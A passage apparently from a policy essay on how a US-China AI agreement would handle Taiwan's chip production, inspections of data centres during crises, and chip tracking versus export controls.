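The 2022 dispute over Taiwan interrupted the climate talks, but China kept its emissions targets. Negotiators of an AI agreement could not avoid the subject of Taiwan, because it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China might accept that precedent, but any crisis over the island would still threaten the inspections. Suspending a climate meeting did little harm to either country, but a government that could not inspect the other's data centres for three months would have to decide whether to keep its own limits on AI without knowing what its rival was doing.

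Trade raises a similar problem. A system that tracked every chip would show American officials where their export controls were failing. Barten proposes that the two countries govern computing power on equal terms and give up the one-sided controls. China would have good reason to ask for that, and the United States would then have to rely on the agreement to do what those controls do now.
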